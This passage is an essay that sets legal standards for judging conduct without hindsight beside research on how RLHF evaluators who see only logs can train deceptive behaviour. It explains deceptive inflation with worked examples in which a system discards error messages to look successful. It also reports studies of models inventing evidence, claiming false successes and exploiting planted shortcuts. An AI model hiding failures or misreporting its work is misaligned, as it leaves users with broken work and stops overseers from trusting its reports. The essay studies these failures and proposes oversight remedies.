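The judges never saw what may have been the most damaging evidence, a report of May 1947 that the American prosecutors did not submit. According to the report, Rendulic had admitted to Norwegian interrogators that the destruction did not appear necessary and that he could have avoided part of it. He may have meant only that it looked unnecessary afterwards, as the judges agreed it did. But if he meant that he had thought so in 1944, he should have been convicted under the judges' own test.

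### Police force without hindsight

The US Supreme Court gave the agent's own state of mind a smaller role in *Graham v. Connor*, its 1989 decision on police force. According to the judgment, published on FindLaw, Dethorne Graham, a diabetic in Charlotte, North Carolina, felt an insulin reaction coming on in 1984 and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a queue and hurried out. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car. The friend explained that Graham was having a "sugar reaction". Graham got out, ran around the car twice and briefly passed out on the kerb. Other officers arrived, decided that he was drunk, handcuffed him, refused to let him have juice and threw him headfirst into a police car. By the time Connor learned that nothing had happened in the shop, Graham had a broken foot and several other injuries.

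The lower courts had considered, among other things, whether the officers acted in good faith or "maliciously and sadistically". The Supreme Court ruled that the officers' motives don't matter. Under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable seizures, force during a stop or arrest is lawful if it would seem reasonable to a reasonable officer on the scene. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether Graham's treatment met this standard.

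A training text from FLETC, which trains federal police in the United States, concludes that the test is whether a reasonable officer could have taken Graham for a shoplifter, not whether Connor honestly did. FLETC's *Part II* explains that the ban on hindsight applies to both sides. Graham could not rely on the later discovery that nothing had happened in the shop. If Connor had learned the next day that Graham had a violent criminal record, he could not have relied on that either. But the friend's explanation was available during the stop, so a reasonable officer would have had to take it into account.

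In a footnote, the Court still allowed juries to consider an officer's ill will when deciding whether to believe his account. An officer who hated Graham might have used reasonable force, but he would also have had more reason to lie about what he saw.

Chang (2022), in *Who Is the Reasonable Police Officer*, reports criticism that the reasonable officer standard is vague, hard for courts to apply and too deferential to the police. The vagueness can lead to the deference. If the Court doesn't say what a reasonable officer is like, a jury may well picture an ordinary one, and then a bad habit that most officers share will look reasonable. Adam Smith had the same worry about spectators who share the prejudices of their society.

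### How far back should a judge look?

Two judges who both imagine a reasonable officer can still disagree about which part of an encounter to examine. Some American appeal courts considered only the moment when the officer perceived a threat. Weil, a law firm that filed a brief against this doctrine, lists the Second, Fourth and Eighth Circuits alongside the Fifth, which covers Texas, in *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Fifth Circuit’s “Moment of the Threat” Doctrine*. Most circuits considered all the circumstances, according to Nahmod (2025), who wrote a treatise on civil rights suits.

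The U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter unanimously in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). In 2016, officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid road tolls. Felix told him to get out, but Barnes restarted the engine and the car began to move. Felix jumped onto the doorsill. His head was above the roof, so he couldn't see into the car, and he fired two shots inside, killing Barnes. He fired the first shot two seconds after stepping onto the sill. The lower courts believed that they could consider only those two seconds, and they ruled for Felix because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life.

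The Supreme Court held that there is no such time limit, because earlier events affect how a reasonable officer would understand later ones. It gave the example of the driver in *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), whom police shot. His car had almost stopped, but he had just led police on a five-minute chase, sometimes at over 100 miles an hour, so a reasonable officer would have expected him to drive off again. Earlier events can also count against an officer. If a driver has just said that his papers are in the glove box, an officer has less reason to fear that he is reaching there for a weapon.

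However, the Court did not decide whether it matters that an officer created the danger himself, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car. Felix argued that an officer who makes a mistake doesn't lose his right to defend himself. Judge Patrick Higginbotham had ruled for Felix because precedent bound him, but he wrote separately that he would have found the shooting unreasonable had he been free to consider the whole encounter. Four Supreme Court justices joined a separate opinion stressing that Felix had no safe choice, since letting Barnes go, chasing him or firing at the tyres might each have killed somebody. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to judge the shooting again.

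### Decisions that judges mostly leave alone

American courts treat company directors leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues has to rebut that presumption, for example by showing that a director had a personal stake in the decision. Otherwise the judge will not ask whether the decision was sensible, unless it had no rational business purpose.

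In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs sued because the team's president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. The other nineteen major-league baseball teams all played at night, and the Cubs were losing money. Wrigley reportedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the suit because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The judges added that they were not ruling that the decision was correct, because deciding that was "beyond our jurisdiction and ability".

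The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, lost in the Delaware case *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). They had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share, far above the market price. They approved the sale at a two-hour meeting after a twenty-minute talk, without reading the agreement or getting a proper valuation. The court held that they had been grossly negligent because, even if the price was good, they had not informed themselves well enough to judge it.

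The usual defence of the rule is that shareholders want directors to take risks. Suppose a venture has a 20 per cent chance of earning $100 million and an 80 per cent chance of losing $10 million. It is worth $12 million on average, but shareholders sue over the failures, and hindsight bias makes each failure look foreseeable. Directors who expected to pay for such losses themselves would turn the venture down. Shareholders can also protect themselves by spreading their money over many companies and selling their shares in a badly run one. Graham had no comparable way to protect himself from the Charlotte police, which is a good reason not to give police officers the same freedom as directors.

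### Honest fools and good liars

The business judgment rule protects foolish decisions if the directors prepared properly. It also gives directors a reason to make their preparation look thorough. They can settle a matter privately, then hire bankers, hold a long meeting and have a lawyer write the minutes. A judge who sees only the minutes may not be able to tell this from real deliberation.

Under a reasonable-person standard, people like Menlove lose however sincere they are. In self-defence cases, English criminal law instead has the jury judge the force a defendant used by the facts as she honestly believed them to be, even if her belief was unreasonable. This helps people who panic or misunderstand, but it also helps liars, because nobody else can observe a defendant's belief. The jury may therefore treat the unreasonableness of a claimed belief as evidence that she never held it.

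Requiring a reasonable belief makes lying harder but doesn't prevent it. A liar has to invent circumstances that would have convinced a reasonable person, and may have to explain why no camera or witness recorded them. An officer can say that a man reached for his waistband, and the person best placed to contradict the officer may be dead. The doctor on the ward took the reading but didn't write it down, so a jury may disbelieve her even though she is telling the truth. A doctor who gave the second drug on a hunch and then wrote a false reading in the chart could win in court.

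### Lawful and right

Courts can reach opposite results about a single act because they are deciding what should happen to the agent. In 1998 a police officer shot James Ashley, who was naked and unarmed, during a night raid on his home in Sussex. A criminal court acquitted the officer of murder, since an honest belief that he was in danger would have been a defence. But in 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that in the family's civil claim his belief would also have to be reasonable. It makes sense to require more before sending someone to prison than before ordering compensation, but whether the shot was right doesn't depend on which court hears the case.

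Even for a perspectivist who goes by the agent's evidence, the reasonable-officer standard does not fully define right conduct. It might seem to come close, because it excludes facts that nobody at the scene could have known, but it permits a range of responses. One reasonable officer might have let Barnes drive away and another might have chased him, and a court could find both responses lawful. The standard does not settle which one an officer ought to choose. The judges in Rendulic's case and in the Cubs case also expressly declined to say whether the decisions before them had been correct.

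The standards define legal wrongs, such as a violation of the Fourth Amendment, but a verdict doesn't make force reasonable or unreasonable. Jurors try to determine whether the force was reasonable, and they can be wrong because they misjudge the danger or believe a false story. Even a mistaken verdict has legal consequences, so a jury that wrongly disbelieves the doctor about the low reading can still make her pay damages.

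## What does a system learn from people who see only part of what it does?

A jury that wrongly disbelieves the doctor harms one person, but if engineers train a system on people's verdicts, a mistake that people make regularly can affect everything the system does afterwards. Engineers can collect these verdicts by asking people to judge written descriptions of conduct or to rate what the system itself has done.

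### Cases that somebody else has described

Suppose a system learns about medical ethics from people's reactions to this description: "A patient with a racing heart has dangerously low blood pressure. The doctor gives the drug that won't lower it further." Nearly everyone would approve. But the writer had already picked out the blood pressure from everything else on the ward that night, including the alarm in the other room and the patient's opinion of his supper, while the doctor had to realise for herself that she should measure the blood pressure again.

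*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for moral sensitivity, the ability to notice such facts. In the first experiment, six models and some members of the public answered questions about 12 short moral cases from published research. They had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of these tasks, and four did significantly better at picking out the relevant features. The best of them, GPT-4o, had about a 58 per cent chance of beating the public's answer.

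For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been slightly better than the public in the first experiment, but its chance of winning a comparison fell to about 41 per cent. The models still gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as the public. Professional philosophers also matched the public on those two tasks, and they weren't significantly better on any measure.

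These are old models, and newer ones may detect more. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each story, so the models were compared with good answers rather than typical ones. But even the harder stories had an author who decided what to include, so reading them perfectly would not teach a system when to gather missing information, such as by fetching a blood pressure gauge.

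Sometimes the person whose conduct is in question writes the account that others judge. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) used 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The narrator knows the whole story and decides how much of it to tell. Language models often side with the narrator even when most human readers don't, so the researchers had a model retell each dilemma without the forum's usual framing. The retelling can remove some of the slant, but it can't restore facts the narrator left out.

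Russo and his colleagues then compared how often people and models approved of the narrator. The rates were close when human readers agreed. When readers were almost evenly split, the GPT models' approval rate differed from the human rate by about 34 percentage points on average. This was because the models often kept giving the same verdict. Someone who asked such a model about a hard case might never learn that people disagreed about it.

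### Mentioning the designers

A different description of the same act can also change people's verdicts. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 adults in the United States about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. All four will die unless someone diverts the train onto a side track, where it will kill one other miner. Some participants read about a repairman at the switch and others about an advanced repair robot. A third group read about the same robot and learned that the company's engineers had programmed it. The rest judged the engineers' decision to program the robot to divert the train.

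| Whose decision participants judged | Diverting is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly. When the description mentioned the engineers, fewer people approved of sacrificing the one miner, and more people explained their answers by rules, such as a rule against killing. Such explanations rose from 17 per cent for the robot alone to 27 per cent when the engineers were mentioned, but Chen and Xie treat this result as tentative because a language model sorted the explanations. The drop in approval is clearest in comparison with the robot alone. Compared with the repairman, the differences in what people thought should happen were small enough to be due to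 chance.

Chen and Xie suggest two reasons for the shift. Engineers who program a robot to sacrifice one person are setting a policy for every future accident, and they have time to deliberate that someone making a terrible choice on the spot does not. People may also object to leaving such a decision to a machine at all. Either would be a reasonable concern. But every robot has designers, so participants who read only about the robot could have considered these concerns and apparently didn't. A system trained on their answers would learn a more permissive standard than one trained on answers from people reminded of the engineers.

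The choice of question matters too. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen, and 43 said that it was permissible but shouldn't. About 13 per cent would therefore have taught a system opposite lessons depending on whether the engineers asked what was permissible or what should happen. This was a single, very artificial dilemma, and the effect may differ in other countries or for more ordinary decisions.

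### How ratings become conduct

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system using people's judgments of its own behaviour. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, people give feedback on the system's output, often by choosing the better of two attempts. Engineers then use this feedback to build a reward model, a program that scores any new attempt by predicting how much people would like it. Finally, they adjust the system so that its behaviour gets higher scores.

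To turn choices into scores, engineers need an assumption about how people choose. According to Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the usual one is that people make mistakes but make fewer of them when the difference is large. If one attempt is worth x more than another, the chance that an evaluator prefers it is

1 / (1 + e^(−βx)),

where β measures how consistently she chooses. With β at 1, she prefers an attempt that is worth 2 more about 88 per cent of the time, and chooses at random between two that are equally good. The reward model reverses this calculation, so if people choose one attempt 88 per cent of the time, it must be worth about 2 more. With enough comparisons, engineers can work out the value of everything the system might do, apart from a constant added to every score, which makes no difference to what is best.

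This works if the evaluators see everything that happened. But someone who rates a coding system usually sees only a log or a summary, and has to guess the rest. Lang and colleagues therefore assume that the rater compares attempts by how much she expects each to be worth, given what she saw. If a finished job is worth 10 and an unfinished one nothing, and she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the system finished, she rates the attempt at 7, whether or not it did. The reward model learns how good the system's conduct looks to her, and the last step of training makes that conduct look as good as possible.

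*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) cites an example from 2017 in which a simulated robot hand was only in front of a ball, but the evaluator thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF goes wrong for the same reason whenever evaluators are very uncertain, including when they can't predict outcomes.

Engineers who use RLHF want evaluators to detect good conduct. But in training, the evaluators' approval counts as what makes conduct good, much as it does under an observer-based criterion. If the evaluators are mistaken, the system cannot learn that from their scores.

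### Two ways to look better

Lang and colleagues define an evaluator's overestimation error as how far she rates something above its true value, and her underestimation error as how far she rates it below. They then compare policies (rules for what the system does in each situation) by averaging these errors over everything that might happen under each policy.

A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with another policy, if it looks better to the evaluator and increases her average overestimation error. It shows overjustification if it reduces her average underestimation error but is actually worse. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets her adviser for an hour each week. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time planning. If she spends the full hour on every detail of her work, her adviser will know more accurately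 how hard she worked, but they won't have planned anything.

Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that observations are deterministic, so the same events always leave the same record. Different events may still leave identical records. Suppose the policy that looks best to the evaluator isn't truly one of the best, and a truly best policy doesn't look best to her. By the theorem, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one.

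The reason is simple arithmetic. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation.

The policy that looks best to the evaluator has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. She must therefore overestimate its value more (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less (overjustification) than she does for the truly best policy.

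These definitions don't require the system to intend to deceive anyone or even to represent the evaluator's beliefs. People who exploit hidden information, like the selfish givers who passed off their choices as bad luck, presumably know what they are doing. But a system could learn to behave similarly only because doing so got higher scores in training.

### The hidden error

In the first of Lang and colleagues' two worked examples, a user asks a system to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that lets programs do calculations on a graphics card. Installing the driver adds 1 to the system's reward and installing CUDA adds another 10, but a failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5. The system can also add an instruction that discards error messages. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r, because people dislike having errors hidden from them.

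The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows that the driver is installed and contains nothing about CUDA, either the system stopped after the driver, for a total value of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let h be the probability she gives to a hidden error. The log then looks worth 1 − h(5 + r) to her. If the error were visible, the total would be 1 − 5 = −4. So a hidden failure looks better to her than a visible one whenever

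h < 5 / (5 + r).

If r is 1, the threshold is five-sixths, so training stops favouring the trick only if the evaluator is more than 83 per cent sure that there was a failure when the log shows no errors. If she disliked hidden errors much more, so that r was 5, she would need to be just over 50 per cent sure.

The table shows the whole calculation when r is 1 and CUDA has an even chance of installing properly.

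| What the system does after installing the driver | True value | Apparent value if h is 50% | Apparent value if h is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The best policy for the user is to try to install CUDA and log any error. If an evaluator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the system is hiding an error, she overestimates the value of a policy that hides errors by 1.5, and training selects that policy. This is called deceptive inflation. If her suspicion is 90 per cent, training selects the policy she wants.

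Making evaluators very suspicious can train the wrong behaviour. Suppose CUDA has only a 10 per cent chance of installing properly. The system should then stop after the driver, because trying has a true value of −2.5. But stopping looks worth −4.4 to the evaluator with a suspicion of 90 per cent, since it leaves the same log as a hidden failure. Training therefore selects a policy that tries to install CUDA and logs the likely failure. This is called overjustification, and people do it too. A doctor whose colleagues suspect her of cutting corners may order a test she knows is pointless so that the result will be in the chart.

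The evaluator would make neither mistake if she knew the system's policy and reasoned perfectly from it. If she knew that the system always tried to install CUDA and hid its errors, she would know that a silent log meant the installation had failed, and hiding the errors would gain the system nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true values are then the same on average, but they regard this case as unrealistic. Training keeps changing what the system does, so an evaluator who once judged correctly how often it hid errors could soon be wrong.

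### The log that nobody wanted

In the other example, the user asks the system to install Python and then NumPy, a Python package for numerical work. This time, the log shows errors by default but not successes. The system can choose a "verbose" setting that prints proof of a successful installation, but the user would rather not read that output.

Python is worth the same whatever the system does next, so we can leave it out. A quiet installation of NumPy is worth 5, a verbose one is worth 5 − r, a failure is worth −1, and not trying is worth nothing. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and t the evaluator's confidence that silence means success. If the system doesn't try, the silent log looks worth 5t to her. If it tries with the verbose setting, she sees exactly what happened, and on average this is worth p(5 − r) − (1 − p), or p(6 − r) − 1. Training therefore selects doing nothing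 if

t > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5,

and the verbose setting if t is below that threshold.

With r at 1 and an even chance of success, the threshold for the evaluator's confidence is 30 per cent. If she is only 10 per cent confident, she thinks a silent log is worth 0.5. The verbose setting is worth 1.5, so the system learns to use it. This is overjustification, because 1.5 is 0.5 less than a quiet attempt would really be worth. If she is 90 per cent confident, she thinks a silent log is worth 4.5, and the system learns deceptive inflation, stopping after Python and letting her assume that NumPy is there too.

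Training never selects the quiet attempt that the user would prefer, however much or little the evaluator trusts the system. A successful quiet attempt leaves the same log as doing nothing, while a failed one leaves an error that the evaluator sees, so quiet attempts look worse to her overall than doing nothing. In the CUDA example with even odds, by contrast, an evaluator with the right amount of suspicion could get what she wanted.

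Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by training small systems on the choices of a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA example, behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, it did so in all but four cases. In those four, the system used verbose logging when the formula predicted it would do nothing. These experiments confirm the algebra, but they don't measure how often anything similar happens with real evaluators and real software.

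### What language models have done

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that human ratings can have this effect on language models. In the study, people judged models' answers before and after RLHF. After the training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on questions about a text and by 18 per cent on programming problems. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reproduces results from the study in which perceived performance rose by 9.4 while true performance fell by 1.8. The models had learned to invent evidence, make consistent but fallacious arguments, and write unreadable code that would pass a superficial check.

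Nobody in that study asked the models to mislead people, and the study compared the same models before and after training, so it is fairly likely that the training was responsible. More recent studies test only finished models, so they can show whether a model satisfies its evaluators without doing the work, but not whether training on human ratings caused this.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five models on 108 professional tasks marked by computer programs. For the 97 tasks they could mark again, they traced each answer through the record of the model's actions. Claude Opus 5 gave answers with no traceable work behind them on 10 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 49. Usually the model had produced a correct value that it had neither calculated nor read anywhere. The researchers checked GPT-5.6 Sol's 49 cases by hand and confirmed them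 all.

Sediqin and colleagues also looked for cases where a model claimed success but re-marking confirmed that its work had failed. Claude Opus 5 did this on 17 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55. In about half of Sonnet's cases, the model exaggerated, for example by reporting that all checks had passed when its own numbers fell short, and the work had no other concrete defect. The researchers stress that they can show that a report was false but not that the model knew it was, and that an answer without traceable work doesn't prove an intention to cheat.

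They then applied four checks to 84 results that had originally received a pass. The work had to pass again when re-marked, the answer had to be traceable, the model's report could not contain a serious false claim, and the result had to stay in the same band, such as pass or fail, over five attempts. Only 19 results met all four conditions. On a second set of tasks, which tested models on command-line work, 76 of 180 passes met all four. Most of the failures there were results that changed between attempts. An evaluator who saw one lucky attempt would overrate a model whose results vary in this way, even if its report was honest.

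Telling models not to take shortcuts may not help much. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, so that a model could raise its score without a genuine improvement. The seven models tested did this in 57 per cent of runs on average. The rate was 60 per cent with the basic instructions and 54 per cent when the instructions included a rule about validity. The rule seemed to lower GPT-5.4's rate from 62 to 38 per cent, but some other models hardly changed. Two language models classified runs as cheating or not, using records of what each tested model had read, written and submitted, so the exact rates depend on those classifications.

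Language models can be poor judges of whether another model has done its task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which a model might tell a customer that it had processed a refund when the database contained none. Advani asked five language models to spot these false successes. Given one false success and one real one, even the best setup would have identified the false one only about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The judging models tended to accept confident closing messages as true. In another set of tasks, without closing messages, they favoured long sequences of actions, so training a system on their ratings would reward something like the verbose log.

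False successes made up 45 per cent of the failures in the airline conversations and 47 per cent in the retail ones, but only 3 per cent in the telecom ones. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check whether the problem was fixed, which may be why the models so seldom claimed a success that hadn't happened. But Advani had only one set of tasks of this kind, and those tasks may have differed from the others in other ways.

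## Can a learner correct for what its evaluators cannot see?

The evaluator who praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of it, was wrong about what the hand had done, but she did want it to grasp the ball. With information about what she thought she saw, the learner could have attributed her approval to grasping the ball and trained the hand to do that. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* uses this example to introduce a general remedy, which is to model what evaluators believe when they see a given record and treat their feedback as a judgment of the conduct they believed had happened.

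### What the feedback leaves open

Lang and colleagues ask how much a learner could work out this way under ideal conditions. Their learner has unlimited feedback and knows exactly how likely the evaluator thinks each possible course of events is, given each record. Let G be the true value of every course of events. Let B be the operation that averages those values according to her beliefs, so that BG is how good each record looks to her. By their Theorem 5.2, a different set of values G̃ would produce exactly the same feedback if and only if

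G̃ = G + G′ + c.

Here c is the same harmless constant as in ordinary RLHF, and G′ is a set of changes that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, so BG′ = 0. Lang and colleagues also assume that the value of a course of events is the sum of the values of its steps, so G′ must be a set of changes that revaluing individual steps could produce. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ, where ker B contains the changes that average to zero and im Γ contains those that come from revaluing steps. If zero is the only member of both, the feedback determines everything except c.

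Suppose a system asked for sales figures can calculate them, invent them or decline. Calculated figures are worth 10, invented ones −10, and declining 0. The evaluator can't tell calculated figures from invented ones and thinks each equally likely, so any figures look worth 0 to her. Her feedback would be the same if invented figures were worth 10 and calculated ones −10, so even a learner that knew her beliefs perfectly couldn't tell from her feedback which she wanted.

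The learner can resolve the ambiguity in the NumPy example, where a silent log can mean either that the system installed NumPy quietly or that it stopped after installing Python. It can work out the value of stopping from other records, which the evaluator reads correctly. By comparing a run that did nothing with a run that only failed to install NumPy, it finds that a failure lowers a run's value by 1. In other runs, the system installed Python and then visibly failed to install NumPy. Adding 1 to the value of those runs gives the value of installing Python and stopping. Suppose the evaluator is 90 per cent confident that silence means success, and she values a silent log at 4.5 more than stopping. A quiet installation must then be worth 4.5 divided by 0.9, or 5, more than stopping.

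In the CUDA example, a harmful ambiguity remains. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system had added the instruction to discard errors. Including the driver, success is worth 11 either way. But if the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, the learner can infer from her feedback only that their values average 11, and values of 31 with the instruction and −9 without it would fit equally well. With an even chance of success and a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, those values make hiding errors worth 13 on average and logging them worth −6.5. Much smaller mistakes also do harm, because hiding errors comes out ahead if the learner shifts more than 0.5 from the value of success without the instruction to the value of success with it.

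A person would find these values absurd, because it's hard to see why anyone would care about an instruction that had no effect. Engineers could design the learner to assume that people don't care about such instructions, but no amount of this evaluator's feedback could confirm that assumption.

Correcting for evaluators' beliefs can make things worse. Suppose two options look identical to the evaluators and are each worth 1, while a third looks different and is worth 2. Ordinary RLHF correctly picks the third. With the correction, the feedback establishes only that the identical-looking options average 1, so the learner might value them at 5 and −3 and choose the first.

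### The correction in practice

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on both installation examples with a simulated evaluator. They gave the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs and, for each of the 28 pairs of courses of events, the exact probability that she would prefer one to the other. The penalties for hiding a failure and for printing unwanted output were both 1.

| Task and chance of success | What the evaluator makes of a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected for her beliefs |
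|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Tries, and logs errors | Stops after the driver (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% sure of a quiet success | Stops after Python | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% sure of a quiet success | Installs with verbose log | Installs quietly (best) |

Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three of four settings. The remaining ambiguity explains the one failure, which was in a CUDA setting. The other CUDA setting has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. Their theory therefore accounts for only two of the three successes, both in NumPy settings.

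The evaluator might rate the corrected system lower even though it behaves better. When CUDA has only a 10 per cent chance of installing, the corrected system rightly stops after installing the driver. But to her, a log with no CUDA output still looks worse than the ordinary system's attempts, which mostly fail. If engineers tested the correction by asking her to rate the results, they would conclude that it had made the system worse.

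Nobody could know a real evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error about her beliefs causes only a small error in the values the learner calculates. How small it must be depends on the case. A quiet installation is worth 5, and a verbose one, which she can see, is worth 4. If she is 90 per cent confident that silence means NumPy is installed and the learner assumes 80 per cent, it values the quiet installation at about 5.6 and still makes the right choice. If she is 10 per cent confident and the learner assumes 20 per cent, it values the quiet installation at 2.5 and wrongly chooses the verbose one.

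### Modelling people who think in features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* assumes that evaluators think in features, such as whether the system fixed a bug, since real evaluators don't assign a probability to every sequence of commands that could have produced a log. The true value of a run is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about it. The evaluator's rating is the same weighted sum, calculated from the features she believes the run has.

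Suppose an evaluator wants a system to fix a bug and leave the tests alone. If every record convinces her that the system did both or neither, the learner can infer from her ratings only what the two are worth together, say 10. If she also sees some runs that fixed the bug but openly changed the tests, and rates them 3, the learner can infer that leaving the tests alone is worth 7. It can then assign 0 to a run that left the bug in place and secretly changed the tests, although she would rate that run 10.

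In general, the ambiguity disappears if the learner can build the features of every possible run by adding and subtracting the combinations of features that evaluators believe they see in different records. So evaluators can be wrong about many runs without doing harm, as long as their beliefs vary enough from one record to another.

The learner must still know which features each run has, so in the example somebody or something has to know that the bug is still there. It may be easy to check whether a package is installed, but it is much harder to check whether a long mathematical proof is correct. The learner also needs to know the evaluators' features and beliefs. The paper relaxes this requirement by allowing a substitute model, as long as it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. It suggests building substitutes from large AI models, whose internal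 representations may translate into the features people use. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is purely theoretical.

A learner may also not see the whole situation. For example, an assistant sees a user's messages and clicks but not the user's goals. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that estimates such hidden facts with an imperfect model of how the situation changes. The paper assumes that people's preferences reflect correct beliefs about the situation, so its results concern the learner's ignorance, not the evaluators' mistakes.

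They prove an upper limit on the error in the learned values. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

√(d/N) + √ε,

where N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features whose value the learner must estimate, and ε is a limit on the average error in its beliefs. The second part also includes the effect of an adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. Suppose that with 1,000 comparisons the two parts are 0.4 and 0.3. With 16,000 comparisons the first falls to 0.1, but the second hardly changes, so collecting still more feedback would be a poor use of money. The engineers should improve the model of the situation instead. Since this is an upper limit, the real error may be smaller.

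The learner's beliefs at each step depend on its earlier ones, so errors could build up over time. Zolnouri and Cayci show that they stay limited on average if

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Both κ_P and κ_Φ lie between 0 and 1. κ_P measures how far different hidden states can lead to the same next state, and κ_Φ measures how far they can produce the same observations. If the left-hand side is 0.5, the average error is at most twice what one step can introduce, and if it is 0.9, at most ten times. But if some action always leads from two hidden states to two different next states, κ_P is 0 and the condition fails whatever the learner observes. Software often behaves like this, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition may be too strict for nearly deterministic settings.

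### Judging a policy without watching it

An evaluator who knew the system's policy and environment exactly, and reasoned perfectly, would need no correction. Lang and colleagues remark that she could give correct feedback even without seeing anything. For example, the policy that tries to install CUDA and hides any error succeeds half the time. Its successful runs are worth 11 and its failed runs −5, so she can work out before the system runs that the policy is worth 3 on average. If she rated every run at 3, each rating would be off by 8, but the average rating would match the policy's true value.

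Knowing a system's policy is rather like knowing a person's character completely. This suggests that observers who can't judge a single act may still be able to judge the agent's character. Suppose a colleague knew that a doctor always measures the blood pressure again before choosing a drug, and always follows the reading. He could approve of how she practises without knowing which drug she gave last night. But he couldn't tell the patient's family from this whether the drug was the right one, because even an excellent doctor sometimes misreads a gauge.

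An observer would also have to learn a doctor's habits from earlier acts, which he saw only in part, so her record helps him mainly if somebody has checked it. Engineers have one advantage over him, because they can run copies of a system in thousands of test situations and inspect the results, which nobody can do with a doctor. The tests show the system's policy only if the system behaves the same way outside them.

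### Giving the evaluator more information

Engineers can try to correct an evaluator's mistaken beliefs instead of modelling them, for example by inspecting a random sample of runs completely. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few full evaluations, which take more resources, with many partial ones, but did not test this.

How many inspections the engineers need depends on how they use them. In the CUDA example with even odds, an evaluator who is 50 per cent suspicious of a silent log values the policy of hiding errors at 4.5, when it is really worth 3 and logging errors is worth 3.5. If training averages her numerical scores, inspecting a share q of the runs makes hiding look worth 4.5 − 1.5q, so the engineers would have to inspect more than two-thirds of the runs before logging looked better. If the learner keeps the inspected runs separate, a much smaller share could be enough, because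 a few inspected successes would show that the instruction to discard errors doesn't make a success more valuable. That would remove the ambiguity that made the correction fail.

Inspection relies on the evaluator understanding what she sees. Someone can read every line of a proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Inspection also relies on the system behaving no better on the runs that people will inspect than on other runs. A system could learn to behave better on inspected runs if anything in its situation distinguished them, much as people in experiments share more fairly when others can see who made the choice.

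Another way is to wait for the consequences. A user who tries to run a program the next day will discover whether NumPy is there, so the system gains nothing by stopping after Python and leaving a silent log. Waiting doesn't help with CUDA. The user already knows from the log that CUDA isn't installed, and using the computer won't reveal whether the system never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. Later consequences therefore expose bad results better than bad conduct that leads to the same result.

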